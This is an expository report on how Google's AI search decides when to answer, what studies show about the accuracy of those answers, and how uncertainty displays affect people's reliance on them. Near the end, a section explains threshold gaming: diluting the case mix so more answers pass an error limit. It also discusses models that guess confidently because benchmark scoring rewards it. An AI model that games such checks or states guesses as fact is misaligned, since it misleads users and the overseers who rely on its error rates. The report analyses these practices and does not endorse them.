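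For searches about health, money or safety, which it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, Google describes "an even higher bar" for the reliability and trustworthiness of supporting sources. It doesn't state that it needs more confidence before answering these queries, though by Chow's rule it should. If having to read the links counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong answer to a trivia question as a loss of 5, the threshold for answering is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. If a wrong answer about a medicine counts as a loss of 100, the threshold is 0.99. Better sources probably make health answers more accurate, but requiring them doesn't determine how confident the system should be before it shows an answer. Many AI Overviews for these queries also advise the user to consult an expert or verify the information.

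The clearest confidence rule in the document applied to AI Mode, then an opt-in experiment. If Google did not have high confidence in an answer's helpfulness and quality, AI Mode would generally return web results instead. Google described this as caution for an early testing phase and expected AI Mode to answer more questions as its confidence grew.

### What outsiders know about the confidence measure

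Google has not published how it calculates this confidence. The 2025 document contains no score, formula or cut-off, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) confirm in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that Google discloses neither its criteria nor its thresholds. Because Google runs its own model, it could use token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers or a separate grader. It could also rely mainly on the quality of the search results, in which case "confidence" would describe the sources more than the answer.

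Google also uses engagement to decide when to show an AI answer. Robby Stein, a Google vice president, told CNN that the system tests whether people engage with AI Overviews on certain kinds of questions, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement*. Where people don't engage, Google stops showing them and applies what it learned to similar searches. Engagement may be a reasonable measure of whether an answer is useful, but it is a poor test of accuracy because readers have no reason to ignore an answer they don't know is wrong.

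Xu and colleagues tried to infer Google's rules by experiment. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, their software ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location and found an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. Searches phrased as questions got one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. The rate for political searches was 7.5%, which fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, but the rate for health searches was 26.6%, almost twice the average. The sample included only 278 health searches, and people may phrase more of those as questions.

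The share of searches that trigger an AI Overview depends heavily on which searches are counted, and half of the trending searches were about sport. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the ordinary searches of US desktop users in early 2026 and found that 42% triggered an AI Overview. Such figures also date quickly, because Google kept revising its rules after the launch (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*).

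Xu and colleagues also broke the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each with the pages cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. In most of these cases they didn't address the claim, and in the rest they contradicted it or each other. Across 19 topics, the share of unsupported claims had no clear relationship with how often AI Overviews appeared, so Xu and colleagues conclude that topics with few AI Overviews are not necessarily safer. A useful threshold could still produce this result, because answering rarely on difficult topics and often on easy ones could leave similar error rates on both.

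Researchers can't judge the threshold from Google's results pages, because they would need to know how often the withheld answers were wrong, and Google doesn't show those answers. Suppose Google answers 40% of searches and gets 10% of those answers wrong. If 10% of the withheld answers would also have been wrong, the threshold doesn't improve accuracy. If 40% would have been wrong, the threshold cuts the error rate to 10%, from the 28% it would be if Google answered every search.

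Google also abstains silently. On seven pages, Xu and colleagues found a message in the code that no AI Overview was available for the search, but Google had hidden it from users. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, by contrast, were notified when the AI had deferred to them. A silent abstention can't mislead people as that notice may have, but it also doesn't warn them that the question is hard.

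### Whether the rule survived the expansion of 2026

In May 2026, Google introduced what it called its biggest upgrade to the search box in over 25 years. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, describes a new "Ask Anything" box below every AI Overview that takes the user into AI Mode. In August, Google confirmed that some AI Overviews now open in full without a click, which pushes the links further down the page. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026), Google said it does this where its systems determine that "it's most useful for people", but its statement didn't mention confidence.

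AI Mode still sometimes returned only links when Common Sense Media's researchers tested both features from 19 May to 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. It did so when a tester wrote "I feel like I am a burden to my family", an indirect sign of suicidal thoughts. Either low confidence or a rule about sensitive topics could explain this. Google had presented returning links when confidence is low as a precaution for the testing phase, and there is no public evidence on whether AI Mode still does so.

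The same example shows that abstaining is only as safe as what Google shows instead. The links included forum posts in which people discussed suicidal thoughts. Common Sense Media argues that withholding an AI answer can be right in such cases, but that Google should then show a verified resource, such as the crisis support box it already uses in ordinary results. In the terms of Chow's rule, the list of links takes the place of an imperfect reviewer, so errors in the links count towards the system's total errors.

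### Health answers that Google removed by hand

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. One contained advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods, which experts said was the opposite of what patients should do and could endanger their lives, according to TechSpot. Answers about women's cancer tests were also "completely wrong" and could lead people to dismiss real symptoms, Travel Tomorrow reports. Searches for the normal range of liver blood tests returned lists of numbers that were not adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Readers could have wrongly concluded that their own results were healthy, according to TechBriefly (2026).

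Google replied that many of the examples came from "incomplete screenshots", and that the answers it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It then removed the AI Overviews for two questions, which asked for the normal ranges of liver blood tests and liver function tests. Gizmodo found that users instead saw short excerpts from ordinary search results. A spokesperson said that Google doesn't comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026).

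Before the removal, the automatic system had allowed these answers to be shown. If it worked as Google described, its confidence in them was high enough to pass the threshold, so either the threshold was too low or the confidence measure missed what was wrong. The liver answers suggest that the measure was at fault. They mainly lacked context, and a check that compares each statement with reputable pages would pass a correct number that needed a qualification. To lower the model's confidence in such answers, the system would also have to check for missing context.

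Removing answers for particular searches doesn't fix the measure. Raising the threshold would also have withheld other doubtful answers, including ones no journalist had tested. Android Authority reports that Google removed the summaries only for specific flagged phrases, not for all health searches. The Guardian had to test rewordings such as "lft reference range" separately, because a block on one phrase may not cover another with the same meaning. Google had written in 2025 that it looks for fixes that help a broad range of similar searches. It may have made such a fix here without announcing it, but its visible response was to remove the summaries for a few phrases.

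### How often the answers are right

The best-known accuracy figures for AI Overviews come from an analysis by the AI company Oumi, which the New York Times commissioned and published in April 2026. Oumi used SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions with one undisputed answer each. It typed the questions into Google, had GPT-5 grade the AI Overviews, and used its own model to check whether the cited sources supported every claim.

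| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers not fully supported by their sources | 37% | 56% |

The second row comes from The Decoder. Accuracy improved, but the answers became harder to verify. In February, only 39% of answers were both correct and fully supported. Oumi found that the sources backed 67% of individual claims, compared with the 89% that Xu and colleagues measured. The two studies used different questions and checked claims differently. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the entire cited page.

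Google objected that the study used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark "known for being full of errors" that doesn't reflect real searches. Oumi answers that people checked a small sample of the grading, and that Gemini models score within about 3 points of each other on SimpleQA and on the corrected version that Google prefers. Google's objection about realism is stronger, because OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that its own older models had gotten wrong, so the error rate on everyday searches could well be lower. The rate could also be higher on questions without a single short answer, including many medical ones. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Ortiz that Google's point about realism was "somewhat valid" but that outside evaluations remain crucial. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology pointed out in the same article that Google has not published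 comprehensive accuracy data of its own that outsiders have verified.

News reports multiplied the 9% error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The result is about 51 million an hour if every search triggers an AI Overview, or about 22 million if only 42% do. Both figures assume that people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

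A more basic limitation for judging abstention is that Oumi doesn't report coverage, the share of searches that produced an AI Overview. When a search produced none, Oumi's software waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. If an AI Overview appeared on half of all attempts at a question, four attempts would find one about 94% of the time. Retrying makes sense for collecting answers, but it discards Google's abstentions. The 9% error rate is therefore a selective risk with unknown coverage, and it may include answers that a user searching once would not have seen.

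### The same tone for right and wrong answers

Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 tests and gave Google's AI features its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk". Google disputed the report, according to *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026). The tests focused on children, and many used deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't measure how the features perform for the average adult.

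On questions with known answers, such as who holds an office, AI Overviews were right 85–90% of the time and AI Mode 90–100%. When a question assumed something false, AI Mode corrected the assumption about 80% of the time and AI Overviews about half the time. When a tester asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data privacy, the AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant. The overview appeared even though Google had written in 2025 that AI Overviews might not appear where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical.

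Common Sense Media found that right and wrong answers had the same formatting, citation style and confident wording. Google's general warning that AI can make mistakes didn't always appear, and when it did, it applied equally to every answer.

Deciding whether to answer and deciding how to word the answer are separate steps, and caution in one does not guarantee caution in the other. Suppose a search engine shows every answer with a confidence score above 0.90, and the scores are well calibrated. Answers that score 0.99 will be wrong 1% of the time, and those that score 0.91 will be wrong 9% of the time. If both are worded with equal confidence, users can't tell which is more reliable. The engine could keep the threshold and word the lower-scoring answer more tentatively, or state that its sources disagree. A higher threshold would narrow the range of reliability among displayed answers,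 but it would also withhold more correct ones.

Google's advice to consult an expert depends on the topic of the search rather than on confidence in the answer, so a sound health answer and a dangerous one could carry the same advice. Laboratory experiments have tested whether searchers respond to wording that does vary with confidence.

When testers repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeats differed in accuracy, depth or perspective. These differences revealed some uncertainty that someone who searches once can't see, because they get only one answer. Google could measure such disagreement before showing anything.

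### What people do when an AI answer appears

People click search results less often when the page has an AI Overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

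These differences held after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and for individual habits. But Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview, and those may be the searches that need only a short answer. The researchers also had to repeat the searches in April to see which produced an AI Overview, so some users may have seen a different page in March.

Agarwal and Sen avoided both problems with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in January 2026 and recorded their searches for two weeks with a browser extension. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest used AI Mode, but so many dropped out that the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

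| Searches | Clicks to other websites per search: AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden | Searches without such a click: AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google generated an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| Google generated none | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |

The first row shows a large effect. The small differences in the second row could be due to chance, as expected, since the extension had no AI Overviews to hide there. The effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page. Hiding them made no measurable difference to how satisfied people were, how they rated the information or how easily they felt they had found it. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen give a slightly larger estimate of the fall in clicks, 39.8%.

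An AI answer therefore leads people to open fewer other pages, which makes weak support for the answer hard to notice. In Oumi's February test, more than half of the correct answers made claims that their sources didn't fully back, which a reader could discover only by opening those sources. But a person who gets a correct answer and stops reading has lost nothing. Neither study of clicks recorded whether the AI Overviews were correct or what users believed afterwards, so they don't establish how much of the change in behavior was overreliance.

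No public data shows what happens to people when Google withholds an answer because its confidence is low. Agarwal and Sen's experiment comes closest, but the extension hid answers that Google had been willing to show. If the threshold works, the answers Google withholds are worse than the ones it shows, and the questions behind them are probably harder to answer from a list of links. The second row of the table includes those searches, along with many for which an AI answer would have been pointless. About half of the searches in that row ended without a click to another site, but the data doesn't show whether users found the right answer, found a wrong one or gave up.

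Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that harm from AI health guidance leaves no record outside the platform, so independent researchers can't measure it. Harm from a missing answer is at least as hard to trace. Google could measure both using low-stakes searches where its confidence is just below the threshold for showing an AI answer. It would show the answer to a random half of users, then ask both groups a question with a known answer. Outside researchers could add the same kind of question to a browser experiment to learn whether the answers Google shows leave people better informed, but they would need Google's help to test the answers it withholds.

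## Experiments that show uncertainty to people who search

Google's AI answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. Researchers have built search tools that mark doubtful answers and tested them on volunteers, with conflicting results. In one experiment, coloured highlights roughly doubled accuracy on a hard question. In another, red shading only made people agree with the AI more often. In a third, even randomly placed hedges improved people's answers.

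### Coloured figures in a search for a car

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments from spring 2023 in which people chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space relative to its length, so every choice had a right answer.

In the first experiment, 90 people compared five pairs of vehicles using either a conventional search engine or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, assigned at random. The last pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because GPT-3.5 tended to report its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time on the first four comparisons. On the last, 93% of the search engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the GPT-3.5 group. Nobody who received a wrong answer refined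 the question or looked up either vehicle again. People with the GPT-3.5 tool took about half as long per comparison, and they rated its results as no less reliable than the other group rated theirs.

The second experiment tested whether highlights would help. It used the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities. The software coloured a measurement red if the model had assigned its main token (for example, "47" in 47.2) a probability of 50% or less. The researchers randomly assigned 120 people to see red highlights only, red highlights plus green ones on the more probable measurements, or plain text.

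On the hard comparison, which again came last, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red only and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most of the gain came from people asking follow-up questions. In the two highlighted groups, 31 people began the hard comparison by asking for the ratio of cargo space to length, and 15 of them asked a useful follow-up question. On the previous comparison, where the model's answer was usually right, only 5 of 24 had done so. In the plain-text group, 19 people began both comparisons this way, and only 2 followed up on either. All 19 got the earlier comparison right and the hard one wrong.

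This result depends heavily on how the researchers planted the error. They gave the model the vehicles' true measurements before every query except the first in the hard comparison. Without those measurements, the model often gave wrong figures with low probabilities on that query. Its other answers were almost all correct and had high probabilities. The highlights therefore usually marked real errors, and anyone who asked again got the correct figures. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong vehicle.

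Token probabilities won't always identify errors this well. If a model assigned a high probability to the figure for the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, for example, the software would colour that wrong figure green.

### Hedges in the model's own words

A search tool can also show uncertainty in a sentence. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use the web. A group of 114 participants worked without AI. The rest saw answers, half of them wrong, from a fictional AI search engine that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

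For one group, every answer began with a plain "Yes" or "No". For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

People who saw answers without hedges agreed with 81% of them and answered 64% of the questions correctly. These figures were 75% and 73% in the group with first-person hedges, and 78% and 68% in the group with impersonal hedges. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges.

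People who saw impersonal hedges did take them into account. They agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, a statistically significant difference. In the first-person group the gap was smaller, 73% compared with 80%, and could be due to chance. First-person hedges seem instead to have made people doubt the whole system. People in that group followed 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group without hedges.

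Participants' explanations fit this account. Among people who saw "I'm not sure", 21% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear", who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People who saw "I'm not sure" were also less willing to use the system in future. However, the comparisons of wrong answers were exploratory, and each group had fewer than 105 people.

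People who worked without the AI got 74% of the questions right, mostly by searching the web, while the AI was right only half the time. Anything that moved people from the AI's answers to their own research, even a random hedge, was therefore likely to improve accuracy. First-person hedges raised accuracy to roughly the level of people who had no AI.

### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

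Villavicencio and colleagues tested displays of uncertainty estimates that came from a model, gpt-4o-mini, rather than being assigned at random. Their medical questions came from the same collection as those in the hedging experiment, and half of the answers were again wrong. The model gave a percentage for each whole answer. To show uncertainty by step, it divided the answer into a main claim and points for and against, each with its own percentage, and people saw these in a diagram. The shading of words reflected token probabilities.

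Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose almost as much when the AI was wrong (from 52% to 57%) as when it was right (from 83% to 89%), so people were no better at telling when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% for those who saw no uncertainty estimate.

Marking uncertain words made people agree more, possibly because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict. Most of a wrong answer therefore has little or no shading, which readers may find reassuring. In the car experiment, by contrast, colour appeared only on the measurements, which people needed to make their choice.

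People who saw scores on the steps opened links on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people assess the answer without leaving the page. People who saw the scores followed wrong answers as often as those who didn't, and were about as accurate. Checking less could still do harm on questions where the web has a clear answer.

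The quality of the scores may explain the lack of improvement. The researchers didn't select answers whose scores tracked errors, because they wanted to reproduce current models' overconfidence. They also balanced the eight answers for correctness and level of uncertainty. If high and low scores were equally common among right and wrong answers, the scores couldn't have helped even an attentive reader tell which answers were right.

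### What readers infer from an answer

A model's confidence can contain useful information that never reaches the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss with 301 people. Each person read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the models' confidence from token probabilities, which participants never saw.

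They call the difference in calibration between the model's confidence and the reader's the "calibration gap", and the corresponding difference in discrimination the "discrimination gap". Both were large. The models' confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates, which is not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. These results cover GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and gpt-4o-mini on trivia. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

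Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage persuasive explanations, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Another possibility is that once a model has produced an answer, it writes whatever text best fits that answer. They did not test either idea.

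The researchers tested whether hedges could close the gaps. They had the models write versions of each explanation that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed these to new readers. They then simulated a system that hedges accurately by keeping only the responses in which the wording matched the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, so readers understand verbal hedges and can use them when they are accurate.

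However, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. With accurate hedges, readers could tell which answers to doubt, but they didn't know enough to find better ones.

### Less trust and better-placed trust

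An uncertainty signal can reduce overreliance by making people trust every answer less or by helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. To see why the difference matters, suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person who rejects an answer always picks the opposite one.

| Reader | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
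|---|---|---|---|
| No signal: accepts 90% of all answers | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Less trust: accepts 70% of all answers | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Better-placed trust: accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 64 | 6 | 78 |

The two readers who see a signal each accept 70 answers, so measuring only overall trust or agreement wouldn't distinguish them. Both also accept fewer wrong answers than the reader without a signal. But compared with that reader, the one who distrusts answers in general makes 12 fewer correct decisions, while the one whose trust is better placed makes 4 more.

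The effect of distrust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, a the share of its right answers that people accept, and b the share of its wrong answers that they accept, then on yes-or-no questions

accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − b).

When half the answers are wrong, accuracy is 0.5 + (a − b)/2, so it stays the same if a signal lowers a and b equally. Half the answers were wrong in both medical experiments, so neither could reveal the harm from general distrust.

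Real search tools are wrong less often. In Oumi's test, for example, about 9% of Google's AI Overviews were incorrect. In Kim and colleagues (2024), impersonal hedges raised people's accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If people reacted in the same way to an AI with a 10% error rate, hedging answers at random would change accuracy on those answers by

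0.10 × 15.2 − 0.90 × 11.7 ≈ −9 points.

First-person hedges would lower overall accuracy by about 2 points. Hedges that appeared more often on wrong answers than on right ones would do better, but an impersonal hedge that appeared on every wrong answer would still lower accuracy unless it appeared on fewer than about 14% of right answers.

The largest experiment, reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), measured trust but not accuracy. In it, 4,927 US adults rated answers from Google's AI search to nine queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. For one group of 817, the researchers added highlights by hand, based on evidence on the web rather than the model's confidence. Green marked statements with a valid reference, and orange marked claims that other web pages contradicted.

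Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.16 points on a seven-point scale and time spent on each page by about five seconds. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it shows high or low confidence. But each page had either both colours or only orange, so they never tested green alone. People rated orange-only pages 0.34 points lower than pages with both colours. If each version appeared about half the time, pages with both colours had almost no effect on trust (−0.16 + 0.34/2 ≈ 0.01), and the whole decline came from orange-only pages.

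Lower trust may have been justified where other pages contradicted the answer. But the participants didn't have to make any decisions based on the answers, so the ratings can't show whether the highlights improved their judgement. The highlighted pages also had no links for people to check.

Another group saw links, which raised trust by 0.09 points. Replacing valid links with broken or irrelevant ones didn't detectably change trust. People may have treated the presence of a link as a sign of quality without opening it.

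Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that links can also help people judge when to trust a chatbot. They gave 308 people factual questions that most people in a pilot had answered wrongly, along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to real and relevant pages, both, or neither.

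Without explanations, links raised readers' agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered their agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Explanations without links raised agreement with right answers to 78% and with wrong ones to 83%. Averaged over right and wrong answers, readers' accuracy was about 45% with answers alone, 48% with explanations only and 53% with links only. A linked page that contradicts the answer gives a reader good reason to doubt it, although links aren't uncertainty estimates.

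Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could unintentionally alert readers to the error. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

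### Why the results disagree

The table compares results without and with each signal. For hedges, the two middle columns compare unhedged and hedged answers within the same group, and the last column compares that whole group with a group that saw no hedges.

| Signal | Task and sample | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures coloured by token probability (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Choosing cars, 120 people | 74% to 42–47% (wrong choices on the hard comparison) | Similar accuracy on easy comparisons | 26% to 53–58% on the hard comparison |
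| First-person hedges placed at random (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | Medical questions, 404 people | 56% to 48% | 92% to 89% | 64% to 73% |
| Impersonal hedges placed at random (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | Same experiment | 67% to 52% | 95% to 83% | 64% to 68% (could be chance) |
| Words shaded by token probability (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Medical questions, 192 people | 52% to 57% | 83% to 89% | 66% to 65% (could be chance) |
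| Model's own scores for steps (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Same experiment | 52% to 52% | 83% to 82% | 66% to 65% (could be chance) |
| Model's own score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Same experiment | 52% to 55% | 83% to 77% | 66% to 62% (could be chance) |
| Hedges matched to token probability, simulated (Steyvers and colleagues) | Multiple-choice questions, 120 people | Not reported | Not reported | No improvement |
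| Colours based on web evidence (Li and Aral) | Rating search answers, 4,927 people | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Links to relevant pages (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Factual questions, 308 people | 78% to 68% | 67% to 73% | 45% to 53% |

Signal quality explains only part of the pattern. The largest gain came from highlights that the researchers had arranged to coincide with an error, much as in the trial where a traffic light warned physicians about planted mistakes. But random hedges also improved accuracy, while real scores from gpt-4o-mini did not.

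The format may account for some of that contrast. A hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, where it was hard to miss, while a score bar or diagram was an extra item on the page that people had to interpret. The participants also differed. Without any signal, people followed 67% of wrong answers in the older medical experiment and 52% in the newer one, so the newer one had less overreliance to prevent. Everyone in the newer experiment had a degree and experience with language models, and their page included a search panel. Many said they checked the answers because they already knew that AI makes mistakes.

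Task difficulty matters because doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one. In the car experiment, a second query supplied the right figures. In the older medical experiment, people without AI got 74% right, mainly by searching the web. Participants found the multiple-choice questions so hard that changing the AI's answer lowered their accuracy on average. Escalating a case to a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the model also lowers accuracy.

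People also have to be willing to check. In the car experiment, checking took one more query, yet 16 of the 31 people who asked for the ratio in their first query didn't ask a useful follow-up question. They received a flat fee with no bonus for right answers, so they had little to gain from checking. In Kim and colleagues (2025), 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Answers were correct 60% of the time when people opened one and 49% when they didn't, although the people who checked may have been more careful anyway. Someone researching their own symptoms has more reason to check than a paid participant, but Google's users rarely open the sources cited in AI Overviews.

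Some of this reluctance is probably habit. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was right half the time and used a browser extension to record which other pages they visited. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. The chatbot gave no uncertainty estimates, so the experiment can't show whether a clear warning would have changed these habits.

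A search tool could check answers automatically for people who rarely check them. In the car experiment, software could have repeated the query whenever a figure turned red and shown the new answer. That would have worked because the researchers had made sure the second answer was correct. A real search tool would need a second source that is more reliable than the first on the questions the tool flags.

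## How confidence thresholds are gamed

Threshold gaming means changing a score, a cut-off or the mix of cases so that more cases pass without the answers being right more often. Unlike the researchers who marked doubtful search results, the people who control the scores in a deployed pipeline often gain from passing off a wrong answer as reliable. The same result can occur without any intent to deceive, for example when a developer trains a model to do well on a test that rewards guessing.

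Changing the mix of cases is probably the hardest kind of gaming to notice. Suppose a contract limits errors to 3% of released answers, and a system releases 600 answers with 18 errors. If the operator adds 400 trivial cases that the system gets right, the error rate falls to 1.8%. The operator can then lower the threshold, release answers to 60 hard cases with 12 errors, and stay within the limit, with 30 errors in 1,060 answers, or 2.8%.

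### Tests that reward guessing

Model developers compete on published tests, so the scoring of those tests affects what they train their models to do. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p) × k on average. This is more than the 0 for abstaining when

p > k/(1 + k).

A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If k is 0, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. The chance of being right must exceed 50% when k is 1, 75% when k is 3, and 90% when k is 9. This is another form of Chow's rule, in which abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1 + k points less.

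If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly, it scores 70 on average by guessing and 60 by abstaining when wrong answers carry no penalty. If each wrong answer loses one point (k = 1), guessing lowers its average score to 40.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why models still state falsehoods after training meant to discourage them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains false statements. They doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the main tests still reward guesses. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive,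 because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of real models' guessing comes from right-or-wrong tests. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and that later training can make models less calibrated. This fits their argument but doesn't show that the tests caused the change.

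### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, made a similar argument when it introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. All but three of the models it tested at the time were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so k is 1.

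Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the share to which it gives a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A few weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

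These hallucination rates are easy to misread as the share of answers that are wrong. They divide wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it left unanswered, so they can rise as a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and leaves 40 unanswered, for a hallucination rate of 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the unanswered questions, the rate rises to 10/25, or 40%, although the share of its answers that are wrong falls from 17% to 12%. Wrong answers also aren't always guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can also repeat common misconceptions.

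The published figures are enough to roughly calculate coverage and selective risk for four models, excluding partial answers. The last two columns of the table show the same results with heavier penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of answers wrong | Score with k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 21% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
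| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 7% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.1 ranks first if wrong answers carry no penalty, Carbon if the penalty k is 1 or 3, and Argon if k is 9. The models might have answered fewer questions if they had been told of a penalty of 3 or 9, so the last two columns don't predict how they would do on such a test. But those columns do show that a ranking can depend on a penalty the models never saw. Kalai and colleagues say more generally that, unless a test states its threshold, no model that makes mistakes can be expected to rank first at every threshold.

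Developers have changed these rates quickly. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the original test because it knew so much, despite a hallucination rate of 88% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Less than a year later, Argon's rate was 4%. On the earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 59% on the current version. These swings suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how much it knows. The rates fell after the penalised test appeared, but the timing alone can't show that the test caused the falls.

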